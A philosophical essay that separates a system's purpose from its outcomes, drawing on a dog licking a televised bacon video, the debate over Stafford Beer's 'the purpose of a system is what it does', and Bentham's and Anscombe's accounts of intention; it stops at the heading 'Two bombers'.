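# Purpose and outcome in describing goal-directed systems

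## What does a dog licking a television show about purposes and outcomes?

People often explain behaviour by its purpose. A bird carries twigs to build a nest, a thermostat switches on the boiler to keep a room warm, and a city runs buses so that residents can get to work. In each case, we explain the behaviour as a way of reaching a result. But behaviour also has results that nobody would use to explain it, and sometimes the result that does explain it never happens. Philosophers, biologists, psychologists and engineers have tried to say what makes a result a purpose, and people raise the same question in politics when they argue about what a police force or a housing policy is "really" for.

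In *Hungry Husky Licks the Screen of a TV Playing a Sizzling Bacon Video*, Dorn describes a husky named Kira who licked a television screen showing a close-up of bacon sizzling in a pan. Her owner, Katlin, said that Kira can't get enough bacon.

A list of the outcomes would include that the dog's tongue went over the glass, that the glass almost certainly got wet (though Dorn doesn't mention it), that no bacon reached the dog, and that Katlin presumably laughed. There is better evidence of laughter and mess for another dog, a golden retriever named Huxley that licked a whole screen showing three slices of bacon. Mazzotti's *Golden Retriever spots his favourite snack on TV* quotes the owner's "lol" and a viewer's joke that it was now time to clean the television.

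Nothing on the list describes what Kira was after. The wet glass and the laughter don't, and the licks come closer but seem to be her way of getting something. The entry "no bacon" says that she got none, when she wanted some. The list doesn't mention other things that didn't happen, such as snow falling in the living room. Whoever wrote it included the missing bacon only because they had already decided what the dog wanted.

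An *outcome* is anything that behaviour in fact brings about, wanted or not. A *purpose*, or *goal*, is the result at which the behaviour aims, whether or not it ever comes about. When things go well the two coincide, which is probably why it's so easy to slide from one to the other. Stephen Butterfill's lecture notes *Instrumental Action* draw the line in nearly the same place. An action is instrumental, for Butterfill, if it happens in order to bring about an outcome, as when someone presses a lever to get a snack, and that outcome is the action's goal. (Butterfill lets "outcome" cover possible states of affairs as well as actual ones, so there the eaten bacon would count as an outcome. In the narrower sense it doesn't, because nobody ate any.)

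Butterfill also warns against confusing a goal with a *goal-state*, which is whatever in the agent links the action to the goal, such as an intention. The dog, Kira, never ate the bacon, so eating it can't have caused the licking. If a goal explains the licking, the cause was something in Kira at the time, some state of wanting bacon, which could exist even though she never got any.

A *means* is something that a system does or brings about in order to reach its goal. Licking the screen was Kira's means of getting the bacon. It couldn't work, because there was no food on the glass, but a means doesn't have to work. A *side effect* is an outcome that is neither the goal nor a means to it, such as the wet glass. Licking and wetting are easy to confuse because the dog can't lick the screen without wetting it. But if the glass had somehow stayed dry, she would have been no further from the bacon.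 Side effects may be foreseen or unforeseen. A bus company knows that its buses produce exhaust, while Kira presumably didn't think about wetting the screen.

A system's *stated purpose* is the one its designers, members or spokesmen say it has. Kira never stated one, so her case is simpler than a ministry's. In *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, Scott Alexander asks whether a charity's purpose is to help the poor or to pay its chief executive a high salary. The charity's leaflets will state that it exists to help the poor, a claim that may be correct, or sincere but mistaken. The donors and the chief executive may also want different things, in which case no single answer fits the whole organisation.

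### Failure and side effect

A system's purpose and outcome can differ because the system fails to reach its goal, or because it produces something besides its goal. Both happened when Kira licked the television, which left the screen wet and produced no bacon. Getting the bacon was still the purpose, since a purpose can go unmet. The example is slightly misleading because, with no bacon among the outcomes, a reader may mistake the wet screen for the purpose.

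Alexander's example of the New York bus system is a clearer case of a side effect without failure. The buses carry people from place to place and emit a lot of carbon dioxide in the process. Failure can also occur without any notable side effect. In another of Alexander's examples, Iran's intelligence agency consistently fails to keep Israel from infiltrating and attacking the country's nuclear programme. The attacks are not a side effect of the agency's work, because Israel carries them out.

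Failures and side effects need different remedies. Fixing a failure requires a means that works, so wiping the television doesn't help a dog that is still hungry. People can often remove a side effect without changing the goal or most of the means, as a city does when it buys electric buses.

The excuses also differ, which matters more when the system is an institution that somebody wants to blame. An institution that says "we failed" implies that it tried, so it needs to show signs of trying. One that says "that was a side effect" implies that it had a different goal and that the bad result was not a means to it. Evidence for one excuse can be useless for the other. For example, evidence that a bus company wanted to carry passengers doesn't show whether it could have carried them with less smoke.

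Alexander invents a case to test whether a list of outcomes and their sizes could replace talk of aims. In it, a government department is dedicated to emitting as much carbon dioxide as possible, and people sometimes ride motorcycles along its vast network of pipes. Like the bus system, it emits gas and helps people travel. Alexander thinks the two differ in their aims, with goal and side effect reversed. A sceptic could answer that they also differ in their figures, since the department emits more gas and helps fewer people travel. Alexander replies that anyone who mentioned the buses would then have to recite how many people they carry, how much gas they emit and how many ants they crush, although most speakers don't know these numbers and don't need them.

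That is an argument from convenience, and there is a stronger one. A badly run bus company with old engines and empty night routes would still be a bus company even if it emitted a great deal and carried almost nobody.

### What the word predicts

Saying that the dog's goal is bacon implies predictions about what it will do next. If the picture changes from a frying pan to a weather forecast, a dog that wants bacon should lose interest, while a dog that wants wet glass should keep licking, because licking wets the screen whatever it shows. If someone puts real bacon on the kitchen floor, only the dog that wants bacon should leave the television. If the screen is already wet, only the dog that wants bacon should lick it.

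Other dogs have accidentally gone through parts of this test. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, described a Labrador that licked a burger on a television and then walked back to its seat, having realised that the burger wasn't real. The realisation is the reporter's guess, but one would expect a dog that was after food to walk away. That's hard to explain if the dog was after wet glass, since licking was already wetting the glass. Woopets reported in *« Il a vraiment essayé d'y goûter », un Maltipoo voit un steak à la télévision* that Joey, a Maltipoo, licked a giant sizzling steak on a screen and, in another video, growled and threw himself on a piece of actual steak.

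The clips are weak evidence. People posted them because they were funny, and nobody varied the picture on purpose to see what would happen. The clips also don't show whether the licking had a goal at all, because a reflex set off by the sight and sound of frying meat would stop with the picture too. They do count against the wet-glass reading, though hardly anyone was defending it. They also show what kind of observation could count against that reading, which a description of the wet screen alone does not.

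Alexander uses prediction in the same way for institutions. Suppose two people are forecasting what Iranian intelligence will do, and only one uses the hypothesis that its purpose is to prevent Israeli infiltration. That forecaster expects the agency to interview security staff in search of spies and to try to intercept Israeli communications. The other, Alexander says, is left wondering whether the agents might take up gardening or ballet. This is a bit unfair, because the second forecaster could guess that the agency will do what it did last year. The hypothesis about purpose is most useful when something new happens, such as a new channel of communication opening, and last year's habits give no guidance. The agency's long run of failures doesn't undermine the forecast, which was about what the agency would try to do.

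A hospital that cures 66% of its cancer patients is a neater case, because two possible purposes fit its past record exactly. It may aim to cure as many patients as its constraints allow, or it may aim to cure 66%. Alexander imagines a year when the cure rate is on track for 70%. A hospital that aimed at 66% would welcome a plan to bring the rate back down, such as getting a Dr. Smith to relapse into alcoholism, but a real hospital would fire whoever proposed it. Alexander also expects that a real hospital would eventually adopt a cheap and easy way of curing more patients. The 66% cure rate is therefore a very regular outcome that the hospital does nothing to protect.

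### Three senses of "purpose"

Kira's purpose, if she had one, was her own aim of getting bacon. People also use "purpose" for what a designer intended a thing to do, and for a *function*, which is what a part, trait or practice is for, whether or not anybody intended it. The television's designers meant it to show pictures, and Kira's tongue has the function of getting food into her, but neither has an aim of its own. On the usual biological account, nobody planned the tongue's function.

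Confusion arises when a purpose in one sense is attributed to something that has it, at most, in another. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an essay about an imaginary machine, warns against assuming that a machine has a goal just because its designer did. The robot's program finds whatever appears blue and shoots it with a laser. If the US Department of Homeland Security built it to attack terrorists in blue uniforms, the department had a goal, but according to the essay the robot isn't minimising anything and merely executes its program. One can doubt that the robot lacks a goal, since that depends on what having a goal requires, and still accept the warning.

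Ordinary vocabulary does little to keep the senses apart. Teaching material from Humber, a Canadian polytechnic, follows the systems theorist Donella Meadows in using "function" for nonhuman systems and "purpose" for human ones such as schools and governments, while noting that many systems are both. Animals count as nonhuman, so Kira would have a function but no purpose, which is nearly the opposite of what one wants to say about her. *The purpose of a system is what it rewards* proposes the definition in its title. A commenter objected that this definition gives no answer for a car, since nobody rewards a car. The objection is right about designed things and their functions, but it is weaker if the proposal covers only organisations, whose members do respond to rewards.

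*Purposes in Law and in Life* (de Almeida, Knobe and colleagues, 2023) used stories to test which sense people use when the senses conflict. In one story, an aristocrat named Lord Bacon finds old land mines on his estate and builds a wall to protect the poor families who walk there. Over the years he comes to despise the poor, and he now cares about the wall only because it keeps out everyone but nobles. Two friends who know the story disagree about what the wall is for. One says it is for admitting only nobles. The other says that Lord Bacon just uses it for that now, and that it is really for protecting people from the mines.

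The 145 American participants rated their agreement with each answer on a seven-point scale and clearly preferred the current use to the original intention. Other versions of the stories went from a bad aim to a good one, and the researchers found no sign that the moral quality of a purpose affected how readily people attributed it. It also made no difference whether Lord Bacon had built a wall or made a rule that fined trespassers. A separate group of 150 lawyers and law students in Brazil, who read only about rules, showed the same preference.

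Earlier experiments, which de Almeida and colleagues review, suggest that one person's new use for an object may not change what people think it is for. People still say that a bug-catching device is for catching bugs when one new owner uses it to collect raindrops. But when a whole community decides to use its drinking straws as windchimes, people say that the straws are for making sounds. Lord Bacon was also only one person, yet his change of mind was enough. That may be because he had built the wall, but de Almeida and colleagues leave the question open.

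The friends arguing about the wall don't dispute any facts. Both know about the mines and the nobles. Once each has said whether "purpose" means the original intention or the current use, they have little left to argue about.

Such quarrels can still matter in practice. De Almeida and colleagues describe the case of John Yates, a fisherman who had undersized fish thrown overboard to hide them from the authorities. A court convicted him of destroying a "tangible object". Critics answered that the legislature had passed the rule to crack down on professionals who abet financial fraud, and the main opinion in the US Supreme Court agreed. A judge who reads rules by their purpose must first choose a sense of "purpose", and that choice can determine the verdict when the legislature's intention and current practice conflict.

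Arguments about institutions tend to mix the two kinds of disagreement. Alexander's essay is part of a dispute over the cyberneticist Stafford Beer's slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does", and it responds to Reddy, among others, who wrote *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*. Reddy had said that innovation and rapid change may be the Civil Service's goal but can't be its purpose, since its incentives favour caution and slowness. Alexander answered that "purpose" is a synonym for "goal", and would rather say that the goal is rapid change and the effect is to prevent it. They agree about the incentives and the slowness, so this part of the dispute is about a word. But Reddy also argues that if an army could make changes that would massively improve its chances of winning, and doesn't make them, one may reasonably wonder whether it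 is set up to win, or whether in practice it serves to give certain elites their status. A definition of "purpose" can't settle that, because it depends on facts about the army, such as whether those changes are available and who is blocking them.

The dispute over house prices is almost entirely factual. Alexander quotes a commenter who holds that the government raised house prices on purpose to benefit people who own assets. Alexander, speaking of a different country, points to many other motives (suburbanites who like their quiet streets, environmentalists who want to preserve open land, opponents of gentrification). If owners' wish for higher prices were the main cause, he argues, people would support upzoning, which lets developers build more densely and usually raises the value of the land, but they don't. Both sides use "purpose" to mean an aim that somebody has, and they disagree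 about who had which aim. The evidence isn't conclusive, since owners may not know how upzoning affects land values, but one could ask them.

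## Why do some people say that the purpose of a system is what it does?

The slogan behind Reddy's quarrel with Alexander comes from Stafford Beer, a British management consultant and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of how machines, animals and organisations regulate themselves. He published it in his 1979 management book, *The Heart of Enterprise*. *A Constructivist's View of POSIWID* (Harish, 2022) quotes the passage, in which Beer writes that a good observer will attribute a purpose to a system based on its actions, and so on the state that results. He then states the slogan and adds that there is "no point in claiming" that a system's purpose is to do "what it consistently fails to do".

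Beer applied the idea to his own life. His car manufacturer moved spare parts between repair shops so slowly that the car broke down in new ways before the local garage could mend it. Beer guessed that the system might serve the company by tying up as little money as possible in parts, but for the customer it was a system for not supplying them. Beer also lived in west Wales, forty miles from a main-line station, which he had to reach on a small diesel train that was noisy with tourists and had no smoking carriage. He concluded that the purpose of the railway network was to discourage him from travelling by rail, and that of the diesel train was to stop him working or smoking on the way.

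Beer conceded that these examples might be absurd, but he thought they supported a serious claim, that observers impute purposes to systems. On this view, the company and the customer can ascribe different purposes to the same spare-parts system without either being wrong. Harish adds that the observer also decides what the system is, by choosing which variables to look at. Read this way, the slogan makes a weaker claim than it seems to. It also no longer describes purpose as a result that behaviour aims at, because presumably nobody on the railway was aiming at anything to do with Beer's smoking.

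The phrase dates to 1979, though people often give the year as 2001, as Alexander does in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*. Harish traces the passage about the good observer to *The Heart of Enterprise*, and Beer recalls in *Brain of the Firm* that the book came out late in 1979. Beer repeated the slogan in *Diagnosing the System* (1985), and an engineer named Bill Livingston heard it in a speech in Orlando in 1986. Livingston found the phrase ungainly and shortened it to POSIWID. According to *POSIWID stands for Purpose Of System Is What It Does* (2022), in 1993 he gave Beer a pen engraved with the acronym, and Beer "sort of chuckled".

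The 2001 date comes from an address Beer gave at the University of Valladolid in Spain, which a journal published the following March as *What is cybernetics?* (2002). He called the slogan a basic dictum that stands for "bald fact", and a better starting point than assumptions about good intentions, moral judgements or ignorance of the circumstances. Those much-quoted sentences don't mention observers, so someone who knows only this version could easily take Beer to mean that each system has one purpose, which its results reveal. The spare-parts example contradicts that reading.

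### The black box

Cyberneticists often treat a system as a *black box*, which means they record its inputs and outputs and assume nothing about what is inside. Reddy traces this approach to "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", an article by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow that helped to found the field. Their behaviouristic method examines an object's output and how it relates to the input, but not the object's internal organisation. This suits a science that borrowed heavily from biology, because biologists can't ask an organ such as a kidney what its purpose is.

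An analyst who studies a company in this way treats the mission statement as one more output. In the spare-parts case, the analyst would record how many orders came in, how long each took and how many parts sat in the warehouses, then see what changed when orders rose. If the company let customers wait longer but never let its stock grow, that pattern, unlike a single late part, would be some evidence that the system serves to keep stock small. The analyst has to observe how output varies with input, which takes more work than one might expect from the slogan.

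Donella Meadows gives similar advice in her textbook *Thinking in Systems*. She writes that the best way to deduce a system's purpose is to watch how it behaves for a while. If a frog turns right, then left, then round, and catches a fly each time, its purpose has to do with catching flies, not with turning. If a government proclaims its interest in the environment but allocates little money or effort to it, Meadows concludes that protecting the environment is not the government's purpose.

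One of Alexander's commenters quoted Meadows in defence of the slogan, but Beer's companion claim depends on results and her government example doesn't. Her evidence against the government is that it spends little on the environment, which would still count if the air happened to get cleaner. A government that spent heavily on the environment but consistently failed would pass her test but not Beer's. Her frog example is less clear, because the frog catches every fly. But if it turned towards each fly and missed, anyone watching would still say that it was after flies. Behaviour includes attempts, and an observer can often recognise failed ones.

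Meadows relies on the same distinction when she explains how much purpose matters. She imagines keeping a football team's players and rules but changing its purpose from winning to losing. A team that already lost every week would get the same results, yet it would presumably play very differently. Berrisford, in *Meadows’ generalizations*, suspects her of confusing aims with outcomes. That criticism seems fair to her remark that one purpose of a national economy, judging from its behaviour, is to keep growing larger, but less fair to the football example, where the purpose can change while the results stay the same.

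Alexander accepts black-box analysis as a specialist's method, like the behaviourists' decision to study people without mentioning their inner lives, but thinks it a poor way to understand politics. Alexander's example is President Biden's ban on sending advanced NVIDIA chips to China. If we look only at the output, Biden may have wanted to slow down Chinese AI, save China from buying inferior products, or help keep Chinese people off video games. Nobody takes the last two seriously, because people also know what Biden said, who lobbied him and what policymakers were worried about. A cyberneticist could point out that speeches and lobbying are outputs too, but an analyst who uses them as evidence of aims is no longer setting stated purposes aside, which was part of the method.

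### The case for the slogan

Beer's work as a consultant explains much of the slogan's appeal. Rob, a commenter whom Alexander quotes, describes a consultant whose clients keep telling him about systems they set up for some purpose. The systems don't achieve it, and when anyone proposes a change, the clients defend them by restating the purpose. Rob says this shouldn't work but often does, because most people aren't good at separating intent from outcome. A consultant who replies that the purpose of a system is what it does can at least get the clients to talk about results.

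Rob also argues that once a system's clients know what it produces and keep it running anyway, they have tacitly accepted those results as its real purpose. Rob illustrates this with a joke about a neighbour who complains that coyotes keep eating his outdoor cats, but who replaces each cat with another from the shelter. The narrator remarks that he seems to be feeding shelter cats to coyotes.

The neighbour knows what happens to the cats and could prevent it by keeping them indoors, so he has certainly accepted it. But accepting an outcome is different from aiming at it. If the coyotes moved away he would be pleased, and he wouldn't go looking for new ones. Rob's argument does show that he can't excuse himself by saying that he only wanted a pet. That's a conclusion about blame, and a serious one, but it holds whether or not feeding coyotes is the purpose. (Whether he *intends* the deaths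 that he foresees is an old dispute in ethics.)

Alexander doubts that people really defend failing systems the way Rob describes. He predicts that defenders of a city's homelessness policy would say that their own group does good work and everyone else should change, that the programme needs more money, or that the proposed reform is secretly a plan to gut it. He doesn't expect them to say that the founders' good intentions mean nobody may improve the system. He is probably right that few people say this outright. But a plea for more money usually relies on the stated purpose, since the donor has to believe that the programme is trying to house people. Rob and Alexander both offer only impressions of how these arguments go.

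Dash (2024), in *Systems*, puts the popular case more strongly, arguing that the machine is never broken and that it's very useful to start by assuming a system's results are precisely what its designers built it to produce. The assumption is attractive partly because it blocks a common excuse. A commenter named Brett observes that when an organisation fails badly, its members often blame a few bad apples and insist that the system isn't supposed to do that.

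Sometimes, though, the bad apples are the explanation. Alexander points out that British intelligence did badly against Communism in the 1940s and 1950s partly because many of its staff, including some leaders, were Soviet spies. When other people replaced them, results improved. This is a good counterexample to "never", but a weaker one to a modest version of Brett's point, because an agency that hires so many spies has something wrong with its hiring.

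Another commenter takes the slogan to mean that a system produces some outcome as reliably as if somebody had designed it to, whatever anyone intended. On this view, people shouldn't expect a minor patch to fix the problem, and the system needs to be abolished or completely overhauled. The claim about reliability is often true and worth making, but it doesn't imply that smaller fixes will fail. Diesel buses reliably emit carbon dioxide, yet a city can buy electric ones without abolishing or overhauling its bus system.

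### Description and accusation

In April 2025 the software engineer Nelson Elhage distinguished two meanings of the slogan. One is advice to understand a system through its actual behaviour, whatever anyone intends or believes about it. Programmers need this advice when they debug, for example to check that a subsystem that is supposed to log a message really does. Elhage considers the advice almost a truism, though a useful one, and thinks it roughly fits what Beer said at Valladolid. Squishy Computer's *POSIWID* gives a recent version of the same reading. Its author tends to assume that somebody designed the systems around us, and so looks for a final cause (Aristotle's term for what a thing is for), which on Beer's view is backwards.

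The other meaning is that when a system persistently does harm, one should consider whether its designers or operators want it to, whatever they claim. On this reading, a persistent enough pattern is provisional evidence of hidden intent. Elhage finds this useful too, but only as a rule of thumb to weigh against other evidence. He attributes some of the hostility online to people who intend different meanings and misunderstand each other. There may be more than two meanings. Alexander counted nine among his own commenters, ranging from the observation that things stay the same if nothing changes to the theory that a system's side effects are secretly its whole purpose.

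Neither of Elhage's meanings requires a system's purpose to be the same thing as what it does. Someone who follows the technical advice can describe what a system does without using the word "purpose". Someone who infers a hidden motive is using the word in its ordinary sense, to mean an aim that somebody has. Few people defend the slogan's literal claim, but *POSIWID stands for Purpose Of System Is What It Does* includes a statement that what a system does is its purpose by definition, and that none of the thousands who have adopted the idea has met a counterexample. Under that definition no system can fail at its purpose, so we can't learn anything about systems from the lack of counterexamples. Alexander suggests that people who accept the definition should say "No system has ever failed at its purpose", so that everyone knows where they stand.

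Beer's own writing mixed the technical advice with accusatory phrasing, so the accusation did not come only from later users. In *The Culpabliss Error*, a memorandum for his seventieth birthday, Beer (1996) imagines that within a hundred years there might be an equitable society without hunger, poverty or war. He adds that education "exists to make sure that does not happen". He then explains that we can teach only what we know, and what we know is how to generate the mess that we have. He was complaining of ignorance, but he phrased the complaint as if schools were deliberately preventing such a society, so readers who see the sentence alone can understandably take it as an accusation.

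### Alexander's objections

Alexander's first post, *Come On, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Not What It Does*, appeared on the blog Astral Codex Ten in April 2025. It opens with four examples of what would follow if the slogan were true. A cancer hospital's purpose would be to cure two thirds of its patients. The Ukrainian military's purpose would be to get stuck in a years-long stalemate with Russia. The British government's purpose would be to propose a controversial sentencing policy, resist the protests for a while, and give in when they get slightly bigger. The New York bus system's purpose would be to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide.

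Alexander calls all of these obviously false and explains each outcome differently. Cancer is hard to cure. Ukraine's army is fighting another army that also wants to win. The British disagree about how they should be governed, and different factions hold power at different times, so policy can zigzag without anyone intending it. The carbon dioxide is a side effect. In a footnote, Alexander adds that whenever two countries fight a war that doesn't end in stalemate, one of them loses. If the slogan were true, half of the armies in these wars would exist in order to lose, and by an incredible coincidence each would have fought an army that existed to win.

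Reddy replies that the examples are badly chosen. Ukraine's military could change little to fight more effectively, so its stalemate results from hard constraints and a powerful enemy. Reddy would reserve the slogan for bureaucracies and other large structures whose bad results come from what they reward and penalise their members for. Such a system could get different results by changing its own structure. Reddy's example is the Civil Service, which rewards caution.

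Reddy's restriction is also hard to apply. To know whether the slogan applies, one must already know whether a bad result comes from incentives or from the difficulty of the task, and the result alone doesn't show that. Reddy grants that hard cases require studying the system's structure directly, and offers the slogan only as a starting point. It may be a reasonable one when people know roughly how hard the task is. For example, renewing a passport isn't inherently difficult, so if an office takes a year to do it, the office's incentives are a sensible first place to look for the cause.

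Some commenters took the point about incentives further. Brad cited a version of Pournelle's Iron Law, that an organisation set up to solve a problem employs people who then have an interest in prolonging it. Alexander asked whether fires would decline if a city eliminated its fire department. He also said that the doctors he knows who treat drug abuse mostly do their best, and that drug abuse continues because fentanyl is so addictive. These are good answers to the claim that such organisations generally do more harm than good, but a commenter called hwold had said only that the incentive will have some influence on outcomes. A fire department that slightly neglected prevention would support hwold's claim, even if nobody in it wanted more fires.

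Reddy has a further reason for distinguishing "purpose" from "goal". Goals belong to individuals, and an institution's founders, leaders and staff may all have different ones, so there may be no single goal that could be the institution's purpose. Reddy takes a system's purpose to be the implicit justification for its continued existence, which one infers from the problems it solves. In this sense, a bird's wings are for flight, although nobody had flight in mind. This is a respectable use of the word, close to "function", and Alexander accepts something like it for systems that nobody designed and that have no humans in them. But it covers only the useful part of what a system does. Buses carry people and emit gas, and only carrying people justifies keeping them, so Reddy's definition should give the same answer as Alexander's for buses.

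### The hospital and the 66%

Joost de Wit defended the hospital claim. He wrote that, given its money, its doctors and the approved medicines, the hospital is "precisely designed" to cure 66% of people, and that a system designed to cure 99% would look wholly different. Alexander, who has sat in on hospital administration meetings in a junior role, imagines proposing at one of them that the hospital should have more money. In his scenario, the managers have already thought of that, but insurers won't pay more and donors won't give more. If the system is widened to American health care as a whole, whoever is in charge has also thought of it, but Congress and the President set the budget. Widening it further would mean redesigning the whole country around cancer care and neglecting other needs, such as keeping bridges standing. Alexander asks what use a principle of systems analysis is if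 it can't be used to analyse any system smaller than a country.

Alexander's prediction test is a more direct answer to de Wit. Alexander predicts that the hospital would eventually adopt a cheap way to cure more patients, but would never act to bring its cure rate back down to 66%. The test needs a chance to do better than 66%, because a drop would be much less informative. If a flu outbreak among the nurses pushed the rate down to 60%, the hospital would try to recover whether it aimed at 66% or aimed to cure as many patients as it could. De Wit is right that the constraints explain why the rate is 66% and not 99%, but they don't make 66% the hospital's target.

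Alexander hasn't run this test on a hospital. He relies on knowing how hospital managers would react, and few readers will disagree, but it's harder to be sure about a police force or a planning office. The word "eventually" also allows the hospital a lot of time. Organisations can ignore cheap improvements for years out of habit, so an observer might need a long time to tell a slow hospital from an indifferent one.

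The test can also count against a stated purpose. If an agency turned down a free and easy way of meeting its stated purpose, that would be evidence that its real purpose was different. Reddy's suspicion of an army that refuses easy improvements rests on the same reasoning. The commenter Leah Libresco Sargeant draws a similar question from the Catholic principle of double effect, asking whether the system would switch to doing the good without the bad if it could.

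### Picking one effect

Alexander searched X for examples of the slogan in use and reported the results on Astral Codex Ten. The most common kind of post by far just praised it as a great insight. The posts that applied it almost always took a result the writer disliked and concluded that evil people had designed the system to produce it.

People with opposite complaints can use the slogan on the same system. One post came close to saying that the courts let criminals off lightly, so the purpose of the courts is to get people raped and murdered. Kay, a commenter, argued that American police and prisons keep locking up too many people, especially people of colour, and that this may be what some of those involved want. The slogan fits both complaints equally well, so it can't support either against the other. Alexander thinks the incarceration rate is a balance between people who care a lot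 about safety from crime and people who care a lot about the rights of suspects and convicts, with a smaller influence from interests such as private prison owners.

Choosing the system can be as arbitrary as choosing the effect. The commenter who said that the government had raised house prices on purpose was talking about the government as a whole. Alexander supposes that this government also has something like an Affordable Housing Bureau, which makes housing slightly cheaper than it would otherwise be, while other forces push prices up by more. Even if the government were raising prices deliberately, the bureau's purpose would not be to make housing less affordable, so a complaint about "the system" is ambiguous between the two.

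Ersatz, another commenter, offers a reading that would avoid arbitrarily singling out one effect as the purpose, because it includes all the known effects. If a system took its side effects into account and still judged what it was doing worthwhile, then the side effects are as much part of its purpose as the benefits are. Alexander objects that this makes the word too broad to be coherent, because the exhaust would be as much the buses' purpose as the transport. Beer's view that observers impute purposes to systems also removes the arbitrariness, because each observer may name whichever effect matters to them. But then "the purpose of the police is to intimidate people" describes how policing looks to the speaker, and a police chief could agree with it without changing anything.

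In his 1996 memorandum, Beer told a story about the danger of relying on one measure. The managers of Selfridges, a London department store, divide each department's profit by its floor area to find the best use of the space. The most profitable area per square foot is the rest rooms, which have coin-operated cubicles. Beer remarks that "for some reason" the store did not become a gigantic public convenience. He aimed the story at people who try to understand a whole by breaking it into parts, but it also applies to a critic who takes one output of a police force and calls it the purpose of the whole force.

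Reddy mocks Alexander for judging the slogan by random posters on X. The complaint is fair if the question is whether the slogan has any good use, but weaker if the question is what the slogan does in practice. Its defenders ought to care about the second question, since they judge systems by what they do.

### What remains once the word is fixed

Even if everyone used "purpose" only for a result that behaviour aims at, the defence that Alexander's commenters gave most often could still be stated. They argued that if a system consistently fails at its stated purpose and people don't change it, one should consider that a hidden purpose, at which it succeeds, may matter more. Alexander agrees that one should consider this, and would like people to say it instead of the slogan.

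They would still disagree about how often the hidden purpose exists. Alexander describes a naive view, on which every failing system is pursuing its stated purpose as best it can, and a paranoid view, on which the people at the top always want it to fail. On the balanced view, failure usually has some combination of causes, such as a hard problem or special interests that have perverted the system, and one can't know which without looking closely. Alexander thinks that users of the slogan believe they are moving people from the naive view to the balanced one. In his opinion, hardly anyone has held the naive view since the 1980s, and the slogan mostly moves people from the balanced view to the paranoid one. Rob's clients, who take their own stated purposes at face value, would be counterexamples if they are at all common. To find out how often failing systems have a hidden purpose, somebody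 would have to look inside a sample of institutions that have failed for years, and nobody in this dispute has done that.

Agreeing on what "purpose" means wouldn't settle what a system could have done differently, either. Reddy's distinction between incentives and constraints is useful, but the same rule is often an incentive from one person's position and a constraint from another's. A junior civil servant can't change promotion rules that reward caution, but a minister perhaps can, so whether the slowness counts as a choice depends on whose choices one examines.

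People could also disagree about blame. Alexander says that brutal beatings of suspects, which police sometimes carry out, can be called an unfortunate side effect, like the buses' exhaust. That may be right about people's aims. But suppose that a police chief knows about the beatings, doesn't want them, and could easily stop them but never does. Her critics can argue that she should have stopped them because she knew about them and could have done so easily, without having to prove that the beatings were the purpose of anything.

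## Are foreseen side effects part of what an agent intends?

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), the English philosopher and legal reformer Jeremy Bentham called a consequence *directly* intentional if the prospect of producing it was a link in the chain of causes that led the person to act. He called it *obliquely* intentional if the person thought it likely, but the prospect of producing it was not part of that chain. The police chief foresees the beatings but doesn't want them, and they are not part of her reason for sending anyone out, so they are obliquely intentional.

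Bentham's example is the death of King William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot with an arrow on a stag hunt. Bentham imagines several states of mind Tyrrel might have been in. If Tyrrel never thought of the king's death, or saw no danger of it, he killed the king unintentionally. If he aimed at a stag, saw that he was just as likely to hit the king, and shot anyway, the killing was *obliquely* intentional. If he shot purely out of hatred, the death was *ultimately* intentional, because he wanted nothing further from it. If he shot in order to rob the body, it was *mediately* intentional, because he wanted the death only as a means to the robbery.

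The king's death is Tyrrel's goal if he hates the king, a means if he wants to rob him, and a foreseen side effect if he is hunting the stag. Bentham calls the death "intentional" in all three cases, so a harm can be intentional in his sense even if nobody was aiming at it.

### One action, many descriptions

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe used the word more narrowly. She pointed out that one action has many true descriptions, and that a person can do it intentionally under some of them and not others. For example, a man sawing a plank may also be making a squeaky noise and sawing Smith's plank, without knowing that the plank is Smith's.

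Anscombe asks "Why?" to find the descriptions under which an action is intentional. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks 2004) separates several senses of this question. The answer to why the lights went out is a cause, such as a blown fuse, while the answer to why a man suddenly left a lecture is his reason, perhaps that he needed more coffee. Anscombe counts an action as intentional when "Why?" applies to it in the sense that asks for a reason. People can reject the question by saying they didn't know they were doing that, but "for no particular reason" doesn't reject it, since someone who doodles for no reason is still doodling intentionally.

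Anscombe's main example is a man who pumps poisoned water into a house. He is moving his arm, working the pump, refilling the water supply and poisoning the inhabitants. If he wants them dead, he can answer a series of "Why?" questions by saying that he is moving his arm to work the pump, working the pump to refill the supply, and refilling the supply to poison the people. Michael Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, an encyclopedia article on her book, notes that the man's own reasoning ran in the opposite order, from the end back to the means. His arm may also throw a shadow on the garden, but he would not mention it in any of his answers.

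Anscombe then changes the man's attitude. He still knows the water will poison the household, but when asked about it, he says he didn't care and was only doing his job of pumping. She holds that this is not the kind of answer that marks an action as intentional. Bentham would say the man poisons the household intentionally, though obliquely. On Anscombe's account, he intentionally pumps the water but does not intentionally poison anyone, though he may be just as guilty on either account.

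This seems to let people choose their intentions by choosing their words, a worry Anscombe raises herself. One of her earlier points limits what they can say. If a man claims to be doing one thing so that another will happen, he must accept that "but it won't happen" would defeat his claim. If he says he is pumping to fill the tank but keeps pumping after learning that the pipe is disconnected, he has to explain his pumping some other way.

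Anscombe thought that animals have intentions. In a passage quoted in *See, Its Eye is Fixed on It* (2020), she gives the example of a cat stalking a bird, which has an intention but no distinct way of expressing it. So although nobody can ask Kira, the husky that licked the bacon on the television, why she did it, an observer can answer for her. Kira licks the screen to get the bacon. She wets the glass because her tongue is wet, which is a cause and not a reason, since she doesn't wet the glass in order to do anything. So she licks on purpose but doesn't wet the glass on purpose, even though she does both with the same movement. This would still be true if she came to expect the wetness after many evenings of television.

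Speaks discusses an objection to the role of knowledge in Anscombe's account. A man who presses hard to make ten carbon copies at once may not know, until he checks, whether the writing has gone through to the bottom sheet. If it has, he made ten copies intentionally without knowing that he was making ten. The example is a problem for defining intentional action by what the agent knows, but less of a problem for the question "Why?", because the man can say what he wanted ten copies for.

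### Two bombers

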